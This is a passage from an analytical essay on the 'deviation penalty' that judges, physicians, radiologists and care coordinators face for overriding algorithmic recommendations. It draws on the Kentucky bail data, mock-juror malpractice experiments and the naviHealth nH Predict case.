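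McLaughlin and Spiess expect a heavier penalty for risky errors, since nobody sees what a needlessly detained defendant would have done. In Vice's *California bill would mandate crime prediction algorithms instead of cash bail*, John Raphling of Human Rights Watch claims that judges rarely override recommendations to detain and often override recommendations to release. That pattern would fit their expectation, but it does not hold everywhere. In the Dane County trial, the judge rejected almost half of the recommendations for cash bail but only about one in nine of those for a signature bond. Override rates are also a poor measure of the penalty, because they depend partly on how often the tool recommends what the judge would have done anyway.

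Part of the penalty may need no audience. People generally mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, and what they experience as a loss depends on what they compare it with. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the judge compares each outcome with the result of having followed the tool. If the judge releases someone against advice and it goes well, that is a gain, because a harmless person is free. If it goes badly, that is a loss, and the judge multiplies it by some number λ greater than 1. The judge then behaves exactly as if there were penalties of

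Δ_I = (λ − 1) × c_I and Δ_II = (λ − 1) × c_II

The penalty of 5 in the example corresponds to λ = 2.25. This part of the penalty would remain even if an employer promised never to punish an override.

Kahneman and Miller's *Norm Theory* (1986) suggests why other people might react in a similar way. People judge an event against the alternatives that come easily to mind, and after an unusual action, the usual one comes to mind first. In one of their examples, people expected a driver robbed by a hitchhiker to feel more regret if he almost never picked anyone up. If judges normally follow the tool, a bad outcome after an override makes people think about what would have happened if this judge had followed it too, while a bad outcome after compliance does not. Regret is different from blame by others, which experiments with mock jurors have measured more directly. The theory also implies that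 the penalty varies with local habits, so it should be smaller for dismissing a flag in a department where radiologists dismiss most of them.

### Decisions that protect the decision-maker

Public officials were protecting themselves from blame long before they had algorithms. *C. Y. A* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018) surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. It defined a *defensive decision* as one in which a manager chooses an option that protects the manager over the one that is best for the organisation. The managers reported that, on average, 2.5 of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. Four in five admitted to at least one such decision, and 17% said at least half were defensive in part.

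Artinger and colleagues describe managers who have already made up their minds but hire a consulting firm so that they can blame it if the plan fails. This is very similar to following a recommendation in order to avoid blame. An algorithm that a court or hospital already owns can serve the same purpose at no extra cost.

A defensive decision isn't necessarily a cautious one. Artinger and colleagues give the example of an investor who buys an asset they believe is overpriced because everyone else is buying it. The judge who releases a defendant at 25% because the tool recommended it acts similarly.

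The managers' own examples were mostly about colleagues. Of these examples, 35% involved avoiding conflict and 19% involved giving in to pressure from superiors. Most managers did not regard legal consequences as an important driver. Managers reported fewer defensive decisions when their teams responded to mistakes by looking for causes rather than someone to blame (a correlation of −0.31). These are self-reports from people who chose to answer, and the survey can't establish causation. *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025), a scenario study of 315 managers, comes closer to doing so. It found that defensive decisions increased when both the team felt unsafe admitting problems and the leader came across as inauthentic.

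Neither study involved algorithmic recommendations. They make it plausible that operators follow some recommendations for cover, but they don't say how many.

### The Kentucky natural experiment

Most tools introduce a prediction and a recommendation together, so it is hard to tell whether the recommendation affects decisions apart from the information in it. In Kentucky, the prediction came first. Before the law of June 2011, a court officer phoned the judge about each arrest and could mention whether the defendant's risk level was low, moderate or high. The law did not change how risk was calculated and only added a recommendation to release defendants at low or moderate risk.

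Albright used this change to test two competing theories. If recommendations matter only as information, the new ones should have had no effect, because judges already had the risk levels. If recommendations make certain mistakes less damaging to the judge, release without money bail should have become more common only for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

The data covered about 131,000 first bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013. The law raised the share of low- and moderate-risk cases without money bail by 15 percentage points, from 31%. High-risk cases showed no similar rise. Judges were under little formal pressure to follow the recommendation, since they could override it with a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk".

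The law also made it compulsory to discuss the risk level, which complicates this comparison because the prediction might have been new to some judges too. Albright dealt with this in two steps.

The first step compared defendants with nearly the same score on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. After the law, those on the moderate side were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail. Before the law, when the label changed at that line but the recommendation did not, the gap was already 6.5 points. The share of defendants with earlier felony convictions also changed at the line. Subtracting the earlier gap from the later one leaves 6.2 points attributed to the recommendation.

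Next, Albright estimated how many judges had been using the labels all along. At the line between low and moderate risk the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The jump there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% leaves an effect of between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Only 16% of defendants just above the cut-off got release without money bail, so this is an increase of roughly 30% to 40%. (In a draft of March 2024, Albright had put it at 50%.)

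As a further check, Albright looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors at all. A judge hardly needs a tool to see that such a person is low risk, yet the share released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright argues that the legislature gave judges cover. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) quotes Albright giving the same interpretation, in which some of the blame for a lenient decision passes to the legislature. That seems plausible, but a penalty for departing from the recommendation could produce the same result. In the model, if a recommendation to release halves the judge's penalty for a bad release from 4 to 2, the threshold rises from 20% to 1/(1 + 2), or 33%. Adding a penalty of Δ_I = 1 for detaining someone needlessly against the recommendation instead also raises it to 33%. We can't tell from bail records whether judges felt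 safer about releasing people or more exposed when they demanded money.

The experiment also doesn't cover the situation that worries operators most, in which a judge releases someone against a recommendation to detain. Kentucky never recommended detention, so Albright has only anecdotes about such cases, like the one from Milwaukee.

Judges also often departed from the recommendations, and money bail remained common in cases where the law recommended against it. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that the reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the tools. Its finding on Kentucky conflicts less with Albright's than it appears to, because Albright counted bail decisions, and some defendants who are assigned money bail pay it and go home.

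### Belief or self-protection

People may follow recommendations because they believe them. Suppose the judge in the earlier example put the defendant's risk at 15% before seeing the recommendation, and the tool recommends detention twice as often for defendants who would misbehave as for those who wouldn't. A recommendation to detain should then raise the judge's estimate to 26%, which makes detention the right decision at the ordinary threshold of 20%, even if the judge fears no penalty. An observer would see the judge comply whether the reason was belief or fear, but belief changes the judge's estimate of the risk, while a penalty changes how much risk the judge will accept.

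Belief in the tool doesn't easily explain the Kentucky results, though it may explain some of them. "Moderate risk" only ranks a defendant between the low and high groups, and doesn't indicate how likely misconduct is. When the legislature recommended release for moderate-risk defendants, some judges may have concluded that the danger was smaller than they had assumed. This explanation is weaker for first-time misdemeanour arrests, where the risk was obviously low. Some judges may also have followed the law out of respect for the legislature, rather than because they believed in the tool or feared blame.

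Angelova and colleagues found that judges followed recommendations to detain more often before an election. This increase disappeared soon after the vote. A judge's trust in an algorithm is unlikely to change with the electoral calendar, so self-protection is the better explanation. But an election may make every release that goes wrong worse for the judge, including releases the tool recommended. That would be a rise in c_II rather than in the deviation penalty, Δ_II. Comparing defendants just above and just below the cut-off for a detention recommendation would separate the two. If judges became stricter only with defendants above the cut-off, the recommendation itself would be making the difference.

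Albright suggests a similar explanation for how some judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues reacted to an unrelated violent arrest. The judges may have appeared to overreact to the news because they noticed that mistakes now had worse consequences for them.

A direct test would ask operators to estimate a probability before and after they see the recommendation, and then to make a decision. If their estimates change, they believe the tool, but if only their decisions change, something other than belief is influencing them. People can adjust their stated estimates to fit a choice they have already made, though, so claims of having been convinced would need some checking against behaviour.

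Randomising whether a record is kept would be more convincing. Suppose a hospital permanently deleted the software's flag after the radiologist's decision in a random half of cases, and told the radiologist beforehand which cases these were. Radiologists would trust the software equally in both halves. If they overrode it more often when no record would remain, fear of later blame must have held them back in the other cases. Deleting the flag would not remove loss aversion, so the trial would also give some idea of how much of the penalty an institution could remove.

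An override may also take extra effort, such as a phone call or a form, whether or not it turns out to be right. McLaughlin and Spiess treat this effort as a fixed cost of deviating. A fixed cost of 0.5 would lower the judge's threshold after a detention recommendation to 10%, just as Δ_II = 5 does. But if the judge is certain that the defendant is harmless, a penalty for errors no longer matters, while a large enough fixed cost will still make the judge comply. If operators comply even when they privately have no doubt that the recommendation is wrong, that would suggest the override procedure is too burdensome.

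### When a penalty might improve decisions

The penalty looks wasteful in the model partly because the modeled judge weighs both errors as the court would and uses private information well. Real judges may do neither. Suppose a judge fears bad publicity so much that they set c_II at 19, while the court would set it at 4. This judge releases only people whose risk is 5% or below. A penalty of Δ_I = 3.75 for needless detention against a release recommendation would raise that threshold to 20%, the level the court wants. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that a penalty can help when the decision-maker's priorities differ from the designer's.

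People can also use private information poorly. Many bail judges' overrides did worse than the algorithm, and for those judges a penalty that discouraged overriding might prevent more mistakes than it caused. But it would also discourage the few judges whose overrides did better.

### Recommending less

Where the penalty does distort decisions, the model suggests giving the distorting recommendation less often. The best recommendation may differ from the decision the adviser would make alone. In the main example, where the two errors have weights of 1 and 4, a tool that made the decisions itself should detain everyone above a risk of 20%, but a tool advising a judge who has their own information should recommend detention only above 50%. That threshold should be higher still if the judge fears going against the recommendation.

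A designer could go further and adjust the predictions to suit the person reading them. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, describe a loan manager who treats an 80% chance of repayment as if it were 67%. If the software displays 94%, the manager arrives at 80%. But in their model, once the manager realises the numbers are being adjusted, the software can convey only a rough range. The method also amounts to misleading the person who has to answer for the decision.

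McLaughlin and Spiess's other remedy is more honest. The tool makes no recommendation when it is uncertain, so the operator has nothing to deviate from. They prove that if withholding a recommendation carries no penalty, some such rule always does at least as well as both the operator alone and the tool alone.

Suppose 200 defendants are near the 20% risk threshold. The tool puts half of them at 15% and recommends release, and the other half at 25% and recommends detention. Information from an interview then lowers the estimated risk by 10 points for half of each group and raises it by 10 points for the rest. The judge should release the people who end up at 5% and 15%, and detain those at 25% and 35%. With a penalty of Δ_II = 5, the judge also detains the 50 people at 15% whom the tool had recommended detaining.

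Now suppose the tool gives no recommendation for any of the 200, so the judge has only the interviews to go on. Those who interviewed well have an average risk of 10%, and the judge releases them. The others average 30%, and the judge detains them. The judge makes the right decision in every case, with less information.

The remedy works here because the interview was enough to settle these cases. Suppose the tool also withheld its result for a defendant whose risk it put at 40%. A good interview brings that risk down to 30%, which still calls for detention. The judge, who knows only that the interview went well, assumes a risk of about 10% and releases the defendant. The wider the range of cases in which the tool withholds its result, the more often this will happen.

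Choosing the range is harder in practice than in the model because it depends on how much each operator fears the penalty. A judge who doesn't fear it only loses useful information when the tool is silent. Silence may also be informative if operators learn when to expect it. If the hospital or court keeps the hidden score on file, a lawyer may find it after something has gone wrong, and the operator again faces the penalty. Deleting the score would prevent that but destroy the evidence needed to check whether the tool had been right.

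## How jurors, doctors and the public judge people who override

McLaughlin and Spiess assumed a deviation penalty to work out its effects. Experiments can test whether other people judge a mistake more harshly when it goes against a recommendation, and most of these experiments are in medicine. Participants read a short account of a patient who comes to harm, then judge the physician as if they were on the jury. The cleanest comparison keeps the physician's mistake and the patient's injury the same and changes only what the software recommended.

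### The same dose, with and against the advice

The earliest of these experiments dates from March 2020. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, told US adults about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an approved system called Oncology-AI. The system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. The physician either accepted the recommendation or rejected it and gave the other dose. Each participant read one of the four versions, and in all four the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with a low rating pointing towards liability.

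Legal scholars had warned that physicians who followed unorthodox advice from software would expose themselves to lawsuits, because malpractice law favours standard care. Tobia and colleagues turned that warning into one of four models of how jurors might judge:

- *Follow standard care*: only the dose matters.
- *Follow AI*: jurors blame a physician who rejects the recommendation, whatever the dose.
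- *Follow both*: the dose and the recommendation both count, so a physician who gives the standard dose on the software's advice does best.
- *Discretionary*: neither counts, and jurors leave the choice to the physician.

The ratings from the 1,356 participants who passed the checks came closest to "follow both". When the system had recommended the standard dose, they rated physicians who accepted the advice 5.77 on average and those who rejected it 3.87. When it had recommended the unusual dose, the averages were 5.09 for accepting and 4.55 for rejecting. So they rated a physician who ignored the software and gave the standard dose slightly lower than one who followed it and gave five times as much.

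Tobia and colleagues also tested whether the same averages could have come from some participants caring only about the dose and others only about the software. If so, the ratings should have formed two clusters wherever the two factors conflicted, but there was only one. When asked directly, 77% of participants rated both factors at or above the middle of the importance scale.

Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, after exclusions. They included physicians because German courts usually appoint a medical expert, whose opinion often settles whether the care was adequate. In the US sample, accepting advice to give the standard dose scored 5.45 and rejecting it scored 4.74. When the advice was to give the unusual dose, accepting and rejecting it scored about the same (5.16 and 5.03). "Follow both"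 was again the best description in all three groups.

Both articles sort the ratings by what the software recommended. Sorting them by the dose the patient received shows the deviation penalty more directly, because the physician's mistake is then the same across each row.

| Who judged | Dose given | Software had recommended it | Software had recommended the other dose | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
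| US adults, 2020 | Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 | 1.22 |
| US adults, 2020 | Unusual | 5.09 | 3.87 | 1.22 |
| US adults, 2023 | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 | 0.42 |
| US adults, 2023 | Unusual | 5.16 | 4.74 | 0.42 |
| German adults, 2023 | Standard | 5.24 | 4.94 | 0.30 |
| German adults, 2023 | Unusual | 4.80 | 4.73 | 0.07 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | Standard | 6.03 | 5.79 | 0.24 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | Unusual | 6.07 | 5.31 | 0.76 |

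(The journal printed the 6.07 as 60.07, which is impossible on a seven-point scale. The other statistics for that group fit 6.07.)

In each US sample, overriding the software lowered the physician's score by the same amount whichever dose the patient received. Giving the unusual dose lowered it by a further 0.68 points in 2020 and 0.29 in 2023. So when the software recommends the unusual dose, a physician who refuses loses points for the override but regains some for giving standard care. These two effects nearly cancelled out in the 2023 sample, which produced the near-tie even though overriding still lowered the score.

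The penalty among US adults was about a third as large in 2023 as in 2020. This is a little surprising, because Tobia and colleagues had predicted that any pressure to accept advice would grow as medical AI became more common. Attitudes may have changed, but the samples are hard to compare because exclusions removed almost half of the US participants in 2023 and about a third in 2020.

The German physicians were more lenient than either public, and their average rating was above 5 for every version. Their penalty for overriding the software looks largest when the physician rejected standard advice and gave the unusual dose. Among German adults that penalty almost disappears, apparently because they disliked the unusual dose whether or not the software had recommended it.

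These differences are rough estimates because there were so few physicians. Tacconelli and colleagues counted two ratings as equivalent if they could rule out a gap of half a standard deviation, about 0.7 points for this group. When the software recommended the unusual dose, the physicians' ratings were equivalent by this standard, but the true gap could still have been as large as 0.67 points in favour of the physician who followed the recommendation.

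### A missed bleed that the software had flagged

Jurors may find it harder to excuse a radiologist who dismisses an algorithm's correct flag than a physician who chooses the wrong one of two doses, because the radiologist has missed something visible, while the physician can be wrong without having overlooked anything.

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues at Brown University ran an experiment with mock jurors, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Participants read about a patient or a patient's family suing a radiologist over a missed abnormality, which was a brain bleed for 652 participants and cancer for another 682. Each participant read one of five versions of the case and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, gives the share who sided with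 the patient in each version.

| What participants learned about the AI | Missed bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and its false omission rate is 1% | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI had flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI had flagged it, and its false discovery rate is 50% | 48.8% | 73.1% |

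The software's *false omission rate* is the share of scans it clears that do contain the abnormality. Its *false discovery rate* is the share of its flags that are false alarms.

The share of jurors who sided against a radiologist for missing a bleed was 22.9 percentage points higher when the software had flagged the bleed than when the software had missed it too. For cancer, the difference was 15.2 points. Radiologists who missed the abnormality along with the software did not fare clearly better than those who had used no software.

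Some of that damage may be fair. A flag is evidence that the bleed was visible, and it gives the radiologist a reason to look again. Someone who misses a bleed after a warning has arguably been less careful than someone who misses it without one, even though the patient suffers the same injury. These percentages measure how much an override hurts the radiologist's case with jurors, but not how much of that harm the radiologist deserves.

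In the bleed case, learning about false alarms reduced support for the patient from 72.9% to 48.8%, which was not significantly different from the result with no AI. In the cancer case, it reduced support only from 78.7% to 73.1%. The researchers suggest that participants may have seen one condition, or its outcome, as more severe than the other.

Even in the bleed case, the penalty disappeared only in comparison with a radiologist who had no software. When jurors learned the relevant error rate in both situations, 48.8% sided with the patient if the radiologist had dismissed the software's flag, and 34.0% did so if the radiologist and the software had both missed the bleed. That gap is 14.8 points, and the gap in the cancer case is 16.7. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups learned different error rates, but a defence lawyer shouldn't assume that disclosure removes the penalty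 for overriding the software.

It is also unclear why disclosure helps. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to think "AI is magic" and become more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn that it makes mistakes. AuntMinnie reports that the researchers also suggest that any reminder that the software is imperfect may make jurors more forgiving of a human perceptual error. The 1% false omission rate might also have led jurors to infer that the scan was probably difficult, since software that rarely misses a bleed had missed this one.

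A juror could easily misunderstand the 50% figure, though. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed. A detector catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other 980, which adds about 20 false alarms. More than half of its flags are wrong, although it classifies about 98% of the scans correctly. A flag that is right about half the time is a strong reason to look again, but someone who hears "50%" may imagine a coin toss and conclude that the radiologist could safely ignore the flag.

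The 50% false discovery rate used in the experiment also favoured the defence. In the test of a bleed detector on 4,203 scans, 81% of the flags were correct, so the false discovery rate was 19%. Jurors who heard 19% might be much less forgiving, but the experiment did not test any rate below 50%.

### Forming an opinion before seeing the flag

Disclosure depends on what a lawyer tells the jury after the event, but the same researchers then tested something a radiologist can do beforehand. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, March 2026) describes a 50-year-old who comes to an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms. The software correctly flags the head scan as abnormal, but the radiologist concludes that there is no bleeding. The patient receives t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that is dangerous for someone who is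 bleeding, and suffers irreversible brain damage.

Each of the 282 participants read one of two versions. In the single-read version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the double-read version, the radiologist read the scan without the software and then read it again with the flag. In the single-read group, 106 of 142 participants (75%) judged that the radiologist had failed the duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) in the double-read group.

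The difference is about 22 percentage points, though with groups of this size the true value could plausibly be between 11 and 33. Penn State's announcement of the study, *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, says jurors were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient after a single reading, but the increase is closer to 41%.

Participants in the double-read group seem to have taken the second reading as a sign of care, even though they knew the radiologist had missed the bleed twice. Or the first reading may have shown them that the radiologist had formed an opinion before seeing the software's result. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the double-read radiologist both looked twice and looked first without the software. A third version, with both readings after the software's flag, would show whether the extra look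 is enough.

The double-read result of 53% is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, which used the same hypothetical case. This similarity does not establish that an independent first reading removes the penalty, because the participants were different people and the 2026 experiment had no version without AI and none in which the software also missed the bleed.

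Baird argues in the Penn State announcement that such verdicts push radiologists towards agreeing with the software, which causes patients anxiety and needless follow-up tests. That is plausible, but his experiments recorded the decisions of mock jurors, so they don't show whether expecting such verdicts changes how radiologists read scans.

### Blame for the person who followed

Avery (2022), in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, tested whether following an algorithm's advice protects a person from blame, using a case about bail. The algorithm rated a 26-year-old Black defendant high risk and recommended bail of $40,000, when $5,000 would have been more usual, and the judge agreed. The defendant couldn't pay and spent a long time in jail before the charges were dropped. He was not arrested again in the next three years. Researchers later suspected that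 racial bias had influenced the decision.

Participants divided the fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the judge) to 100 (definitely the algorithm). The average was 37.6, so they blamed the judge more. Another group read that a human expert had made the same recommendation, and their average of 46.8 was not significantly different from an equal split. The difference between the two groups, of 65 people each, was significant but not large. A judge who relies on a recommendation can apparently pass on some of the blame, but less when the recommendation comes from software.

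Avery found a stronger version of this with partly self-driving cars. In 16 invented accidents, the software handed control to a human driver before the crash, sometimes only moments before. On the same kind of scale, 30 participants gave an average of 12.5, putting nearly all the fault on the driver. Other groups of 30 gave similar averages when they divided fault between the driver and the software's developers (12.5) or the company that built it (15.4).

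Avery suggests this happens because people don't see a machine as something that can do wrong. His participants thought the judge had far more of the moral capacity the task required than the algorithm did, and they tended to assign more fault to agents they saw as having more of that capacity. He calls the result a bias against humans. That label seems fair for the drivers who had no time to react, but less obviously so for the bail story, where participants had read that the judge was ultimately responsible and had to review every case, and that the recommendation could only be one factor. Someone who took that seriously might reasonably blame the judge for most of what happened.

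Information changed these judgements too. In a follow-up with 80 participants, half read an explanation of research showing that people perform badly when a machine hands them a decision. Those who read it divided the fault almost equally (49.4), while the others still blamed the judge more (38.3). However, the explanation bluntly told readers that such handovers set people up to fail. Answers also varied more among those who read it, and Avery wonders whether learning that people perform badly made some of them blame the judge more.

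The judge in the bail story obeyed, so the case can't show what an override would have added. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, varied both the advice and whether people followed it. Their 633 US participants judged people who had chosen between keeping 100 points for themselves and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity. Some of those people had first read advice, from a person or from GPT-4, to be selfish or to be generous. Participants could spend up to 20 of their own points, which were worth real money, to punish each choice, and each point spent took three from the person who had made it.

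Participants spent an average of 5.4 points punishing selfish people who had received no advice, 4.3 punishing those who had followed selfish advice, and 6.1 punishing those who had ignored advice to be generous. The selfish act was the same each time, so participants seem to have penalized deviation from advice outside medicine too. They even spent slightly more punishing people who had rejected selfish advice and given to charity (2.2 points) than punishing generous people who had received no advice (1.9).

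Participants punished just as severely whether the advice came from a person or from GPT-4. Some of what looks like deference to algorithms may therefore be a general dislike of people who ignore advice. But this advice was about how to behave, whereas a radiologist's software gives advice about a matter of fact. Ignoring advice to be generous shows something about a person's motives, but dismissing a software flag usually doesn't. Each participant also judged all ten combinations of advice and behaviour, which may have drawn their attention to the advice.

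If a court can't hold software at fault, jurors who blame the software have to assign that fault to someone else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in an experiment with 199 mock jurors, who read about accidents involving generative AI, such as the leak of a confidential manuscript. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company deploying it and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked the jurors to divide the fault again without it.

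In 71 of the 97 cases where someone had blamed the AI, at least part of the AI's share went to the user or the victim, although one could argue that the deployer should absorb it. For example, three participants had started with 10% for the victim, 40% for the deployer, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. One of them raised the deployer to 55%. Another ended with 47% for the deployer and 41% for the user, roughly a proportional increase for everyone. The third put the deployer at 30%, the user at 45% and the victim at 25%. By a stricter test, which counts only increases beyond a proportional one, blame moved to the user or victim in 26 of 95 cases.

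None of these users had overridden a recommendation, and the study didn't give the developer a separate share of the blame. Still, Nguyen and colleagues see a resemblance to Elish's moral crumple zone. An operator may take on some of the software's blame only because they are one of the remaining people who can be blamed.

### From a mock verdict to a real one

The two chemotherapy experiments include both a physician who rejected good advice and one who obeyed bad advice. In the *NEJM AI* experiment, the radiologist who agreed with the software had simply missed the same abnormality. Participants never judged a radiologist who accepted a false alarm and caused needless treatment, so we can't say whether accepting or rejecting a flag would be safer for the radiologist.

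The patient also comes to harm in every malpractice story. This makes sense for a study of lawsuits, but the risk of liability depends on how likely harm is, as Tobia and colleagues point out. Suppose jurors would find a physician liable 40% of the time after a harmful decision that followed the software, and 60% of the time after a harmful override. The override would still carry less legal risk if it reduced the chance of harm by more than a third. A physician with a strong reason to disagree may therefore be legally safer overriding, even though jurors judge harmful overrides more harshly.

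A lower rating does not mean that a physician would lose a lawsuit. In the chemotherapy experiments, only one average fell below the middle of the scale, the 3.87 for rejecting the standard dose in 2020. In 2023, US adults rated that same decision 4.74, so on average they leaned towards thinking that a careful physician could have made it.

Mock jurors decide alone, without the discussion that might correct or reinforce a real juror's hasty reaction to the flag. Even without discussion, a majority vote can widen the gap seen in individual judgments. If 11 people voted independently and the majority decided, the patient would have a 67% chance of winning if each person had a 56.3% chance of siding with the patient, and a 95% chance if each had a 72.9% chance. A difference of 17 percentage points in individual votes would become a difference of 28 points in verdicts.

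Participants also heard no opposing experts, so the experiments show only how jurors respond to undisputed evidence. This could matter a great deal, because a single error rate or a short explanation of handovers was enough to shift their judgements. In a trial, the patient's lawyer would challenge that evidence, perhaps by pointing out that a flag with a 50% false discovery rate still deserved a second look.

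None of the malpractice experiments varied the reason for the override, which is the most important omission for an operator. A radiologist who had found the same fleck on a scan from two years earlier might face much less blame than one who was in a hurry, or jurors might care only that the software had been right. An experiment could test this by keeping the flag, the miss and the injury the same and varying only what the radiologist had checked and written down.

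Most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury, but what the two sides expect a jury to do influences the settlement amount. Tacconelli and colleagues add that hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers can bring the same expectations into everyday practice, so an operator may feel their effect without ever being sued.

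## What disagreement costs at work

Most operators who override a recommendation will never face a jury, but nearly all of them have a manager. An employer can put them at a disadvantage for disagreeing before anyone is harmed, even if the override turns out to be right. The deviation penalty, by contrast, applies only to errors.

Workers who disagree with an algorithmic recommendation may get a bad appraisal, have to wait for someone's permission, have to fill in an extra form or lose standing with colleagues. Much of the evidence for this comes from staff, unions and politicians, and very little comes from courts that have heard both sides.

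### Appraisal and discipline at naviHealth

The best-documented case comes from American health insurance. NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages the care of older people after they leave hospital. Its software, nH Predict, compares a patient with six million others in its database and estimates how many days the patient will need in a nursing home. Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated the company in 2023 for the health news site STAT, in a series reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' finalist page.

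The operators are care coordinators, usually nurses or therapists. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a coordinator can approve further days of care, but only a physician may deny coverage. A coordinator who thinks the predicted stay is too short therefore disagrees by supporting a longer one. Former coordinators told Ross and Herman that most of their requests for extensions failed.

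Internal documents show that coordinators were expected to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the predicted days in 2022 and within 1% in 2023. The target applied to the total, so if the software predicted 100 days for ten patients combined, they could stay no more than 101 under the 2023 target. If one patient needed five extra days of intravenous antibiotics, the other nine would have to shorten their stays by a total of four days.

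A coordinator could miss such a target without doing anything wrong. Suppose the predictions are right on average, but individual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of five days. Suppose also that a coordinator has 250 patients a year, with an average predicted stay of ten days, and lets each patient stay exactly as long as necessary. By chance alone, the total number of days will exceed the predicted total by more than 3% in about 17% of years, and by more than 1% in about 38%. The coordinator can reduce that risk only by shortening somebody's stay.

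The documents are good evidence that the target existed and that it appeared in at least one coordinator's personal goals for 2023. The consequences of missing it are less certain, because the evidence comes mainly from former employees. They told Ross and Herman that supervisors questioned people who departed from the predictions, asked whether those who did so repeatedly needed retraining, and could discipline or dismiss those who missed the target. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for failing to meet performance goals, including the one on length of stay. She had also missed deadlines for filing documents, which she blamed on her caseload, so her dismissal doesn't show that the company would have fired someone for longer stays alone.

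UnitedHealth said it did not give staff incentives to deny care. According to a spokesperson, the 1% target was based on company-wide data and was one of several measures, and missing it led supervisors to look more closely at the reasons. Using company-wide data would answer part of the objection about chance, since random variation nearly disappears across more than a thousand coordinators. But that account is hard to reconcile with a document that listed the target among one employee's goals.

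Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, and the case is still far from a verdict. (The company has since changed naviHealth's name to Home & Community Care, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.) A judge dismissed several claims but let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Both depend on whether UnitedHealth broke a promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

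The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents on the appraisal, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017. The court considered it directly relevant whether incentives and discipline changed after the nH Predict software arrived. It did not find that the company had punished anyone for disagreeing, and it left open whether the company used the software to decide coverage.

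Under Elkins's (2026) *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, the defendants still deny the central allegations. Even if they lose, the verdict will be about what the company owed its patients. Nobody has asked this court to decide whether the company treated its coordinators unfairly.

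We also don't know how often the coordinators who disagreed were right. A widely shared claim is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* traces this figure to the complaint, which took it from the share of appealed denials that were reversed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Those who did probably had stronger cases than most. The reversals are a reason to suspect that the company denied care too readily, but they don't measure how often the predictions were wrong.

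### Having to ask permission

Some operators need someone else's approval to override a recommendation. Lisa Bannon's *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You*, published in the Wall Street Journal in June 2023, describes Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California. An alert warned that one of her patients might have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Beebe thought the alert was mistaken because the patient had leukaemia, which can also cause the abnormal blood count that the software associates with sepsis. She could override the alert with a doctor's approval, but she said she would face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood as the protocol required.

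Beebe had a good reason by the standard set out earlier, since she could name a fact that explained the alert away. She expected to be disciplined, but that doesn't prove the hospital would have disciplined her.

Bannon also reports a survey of 1,042 registered nurses by National Nurses United, a union. Of the nurses surveyed, 24% said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were against their patients' interests. Of that 24%, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 31% said they couldn't, and 34% (about 85 nurses) said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. Because that last group is small and the union campaigns on this issue, the survey is better evidence that such rules exist than of how common they are.

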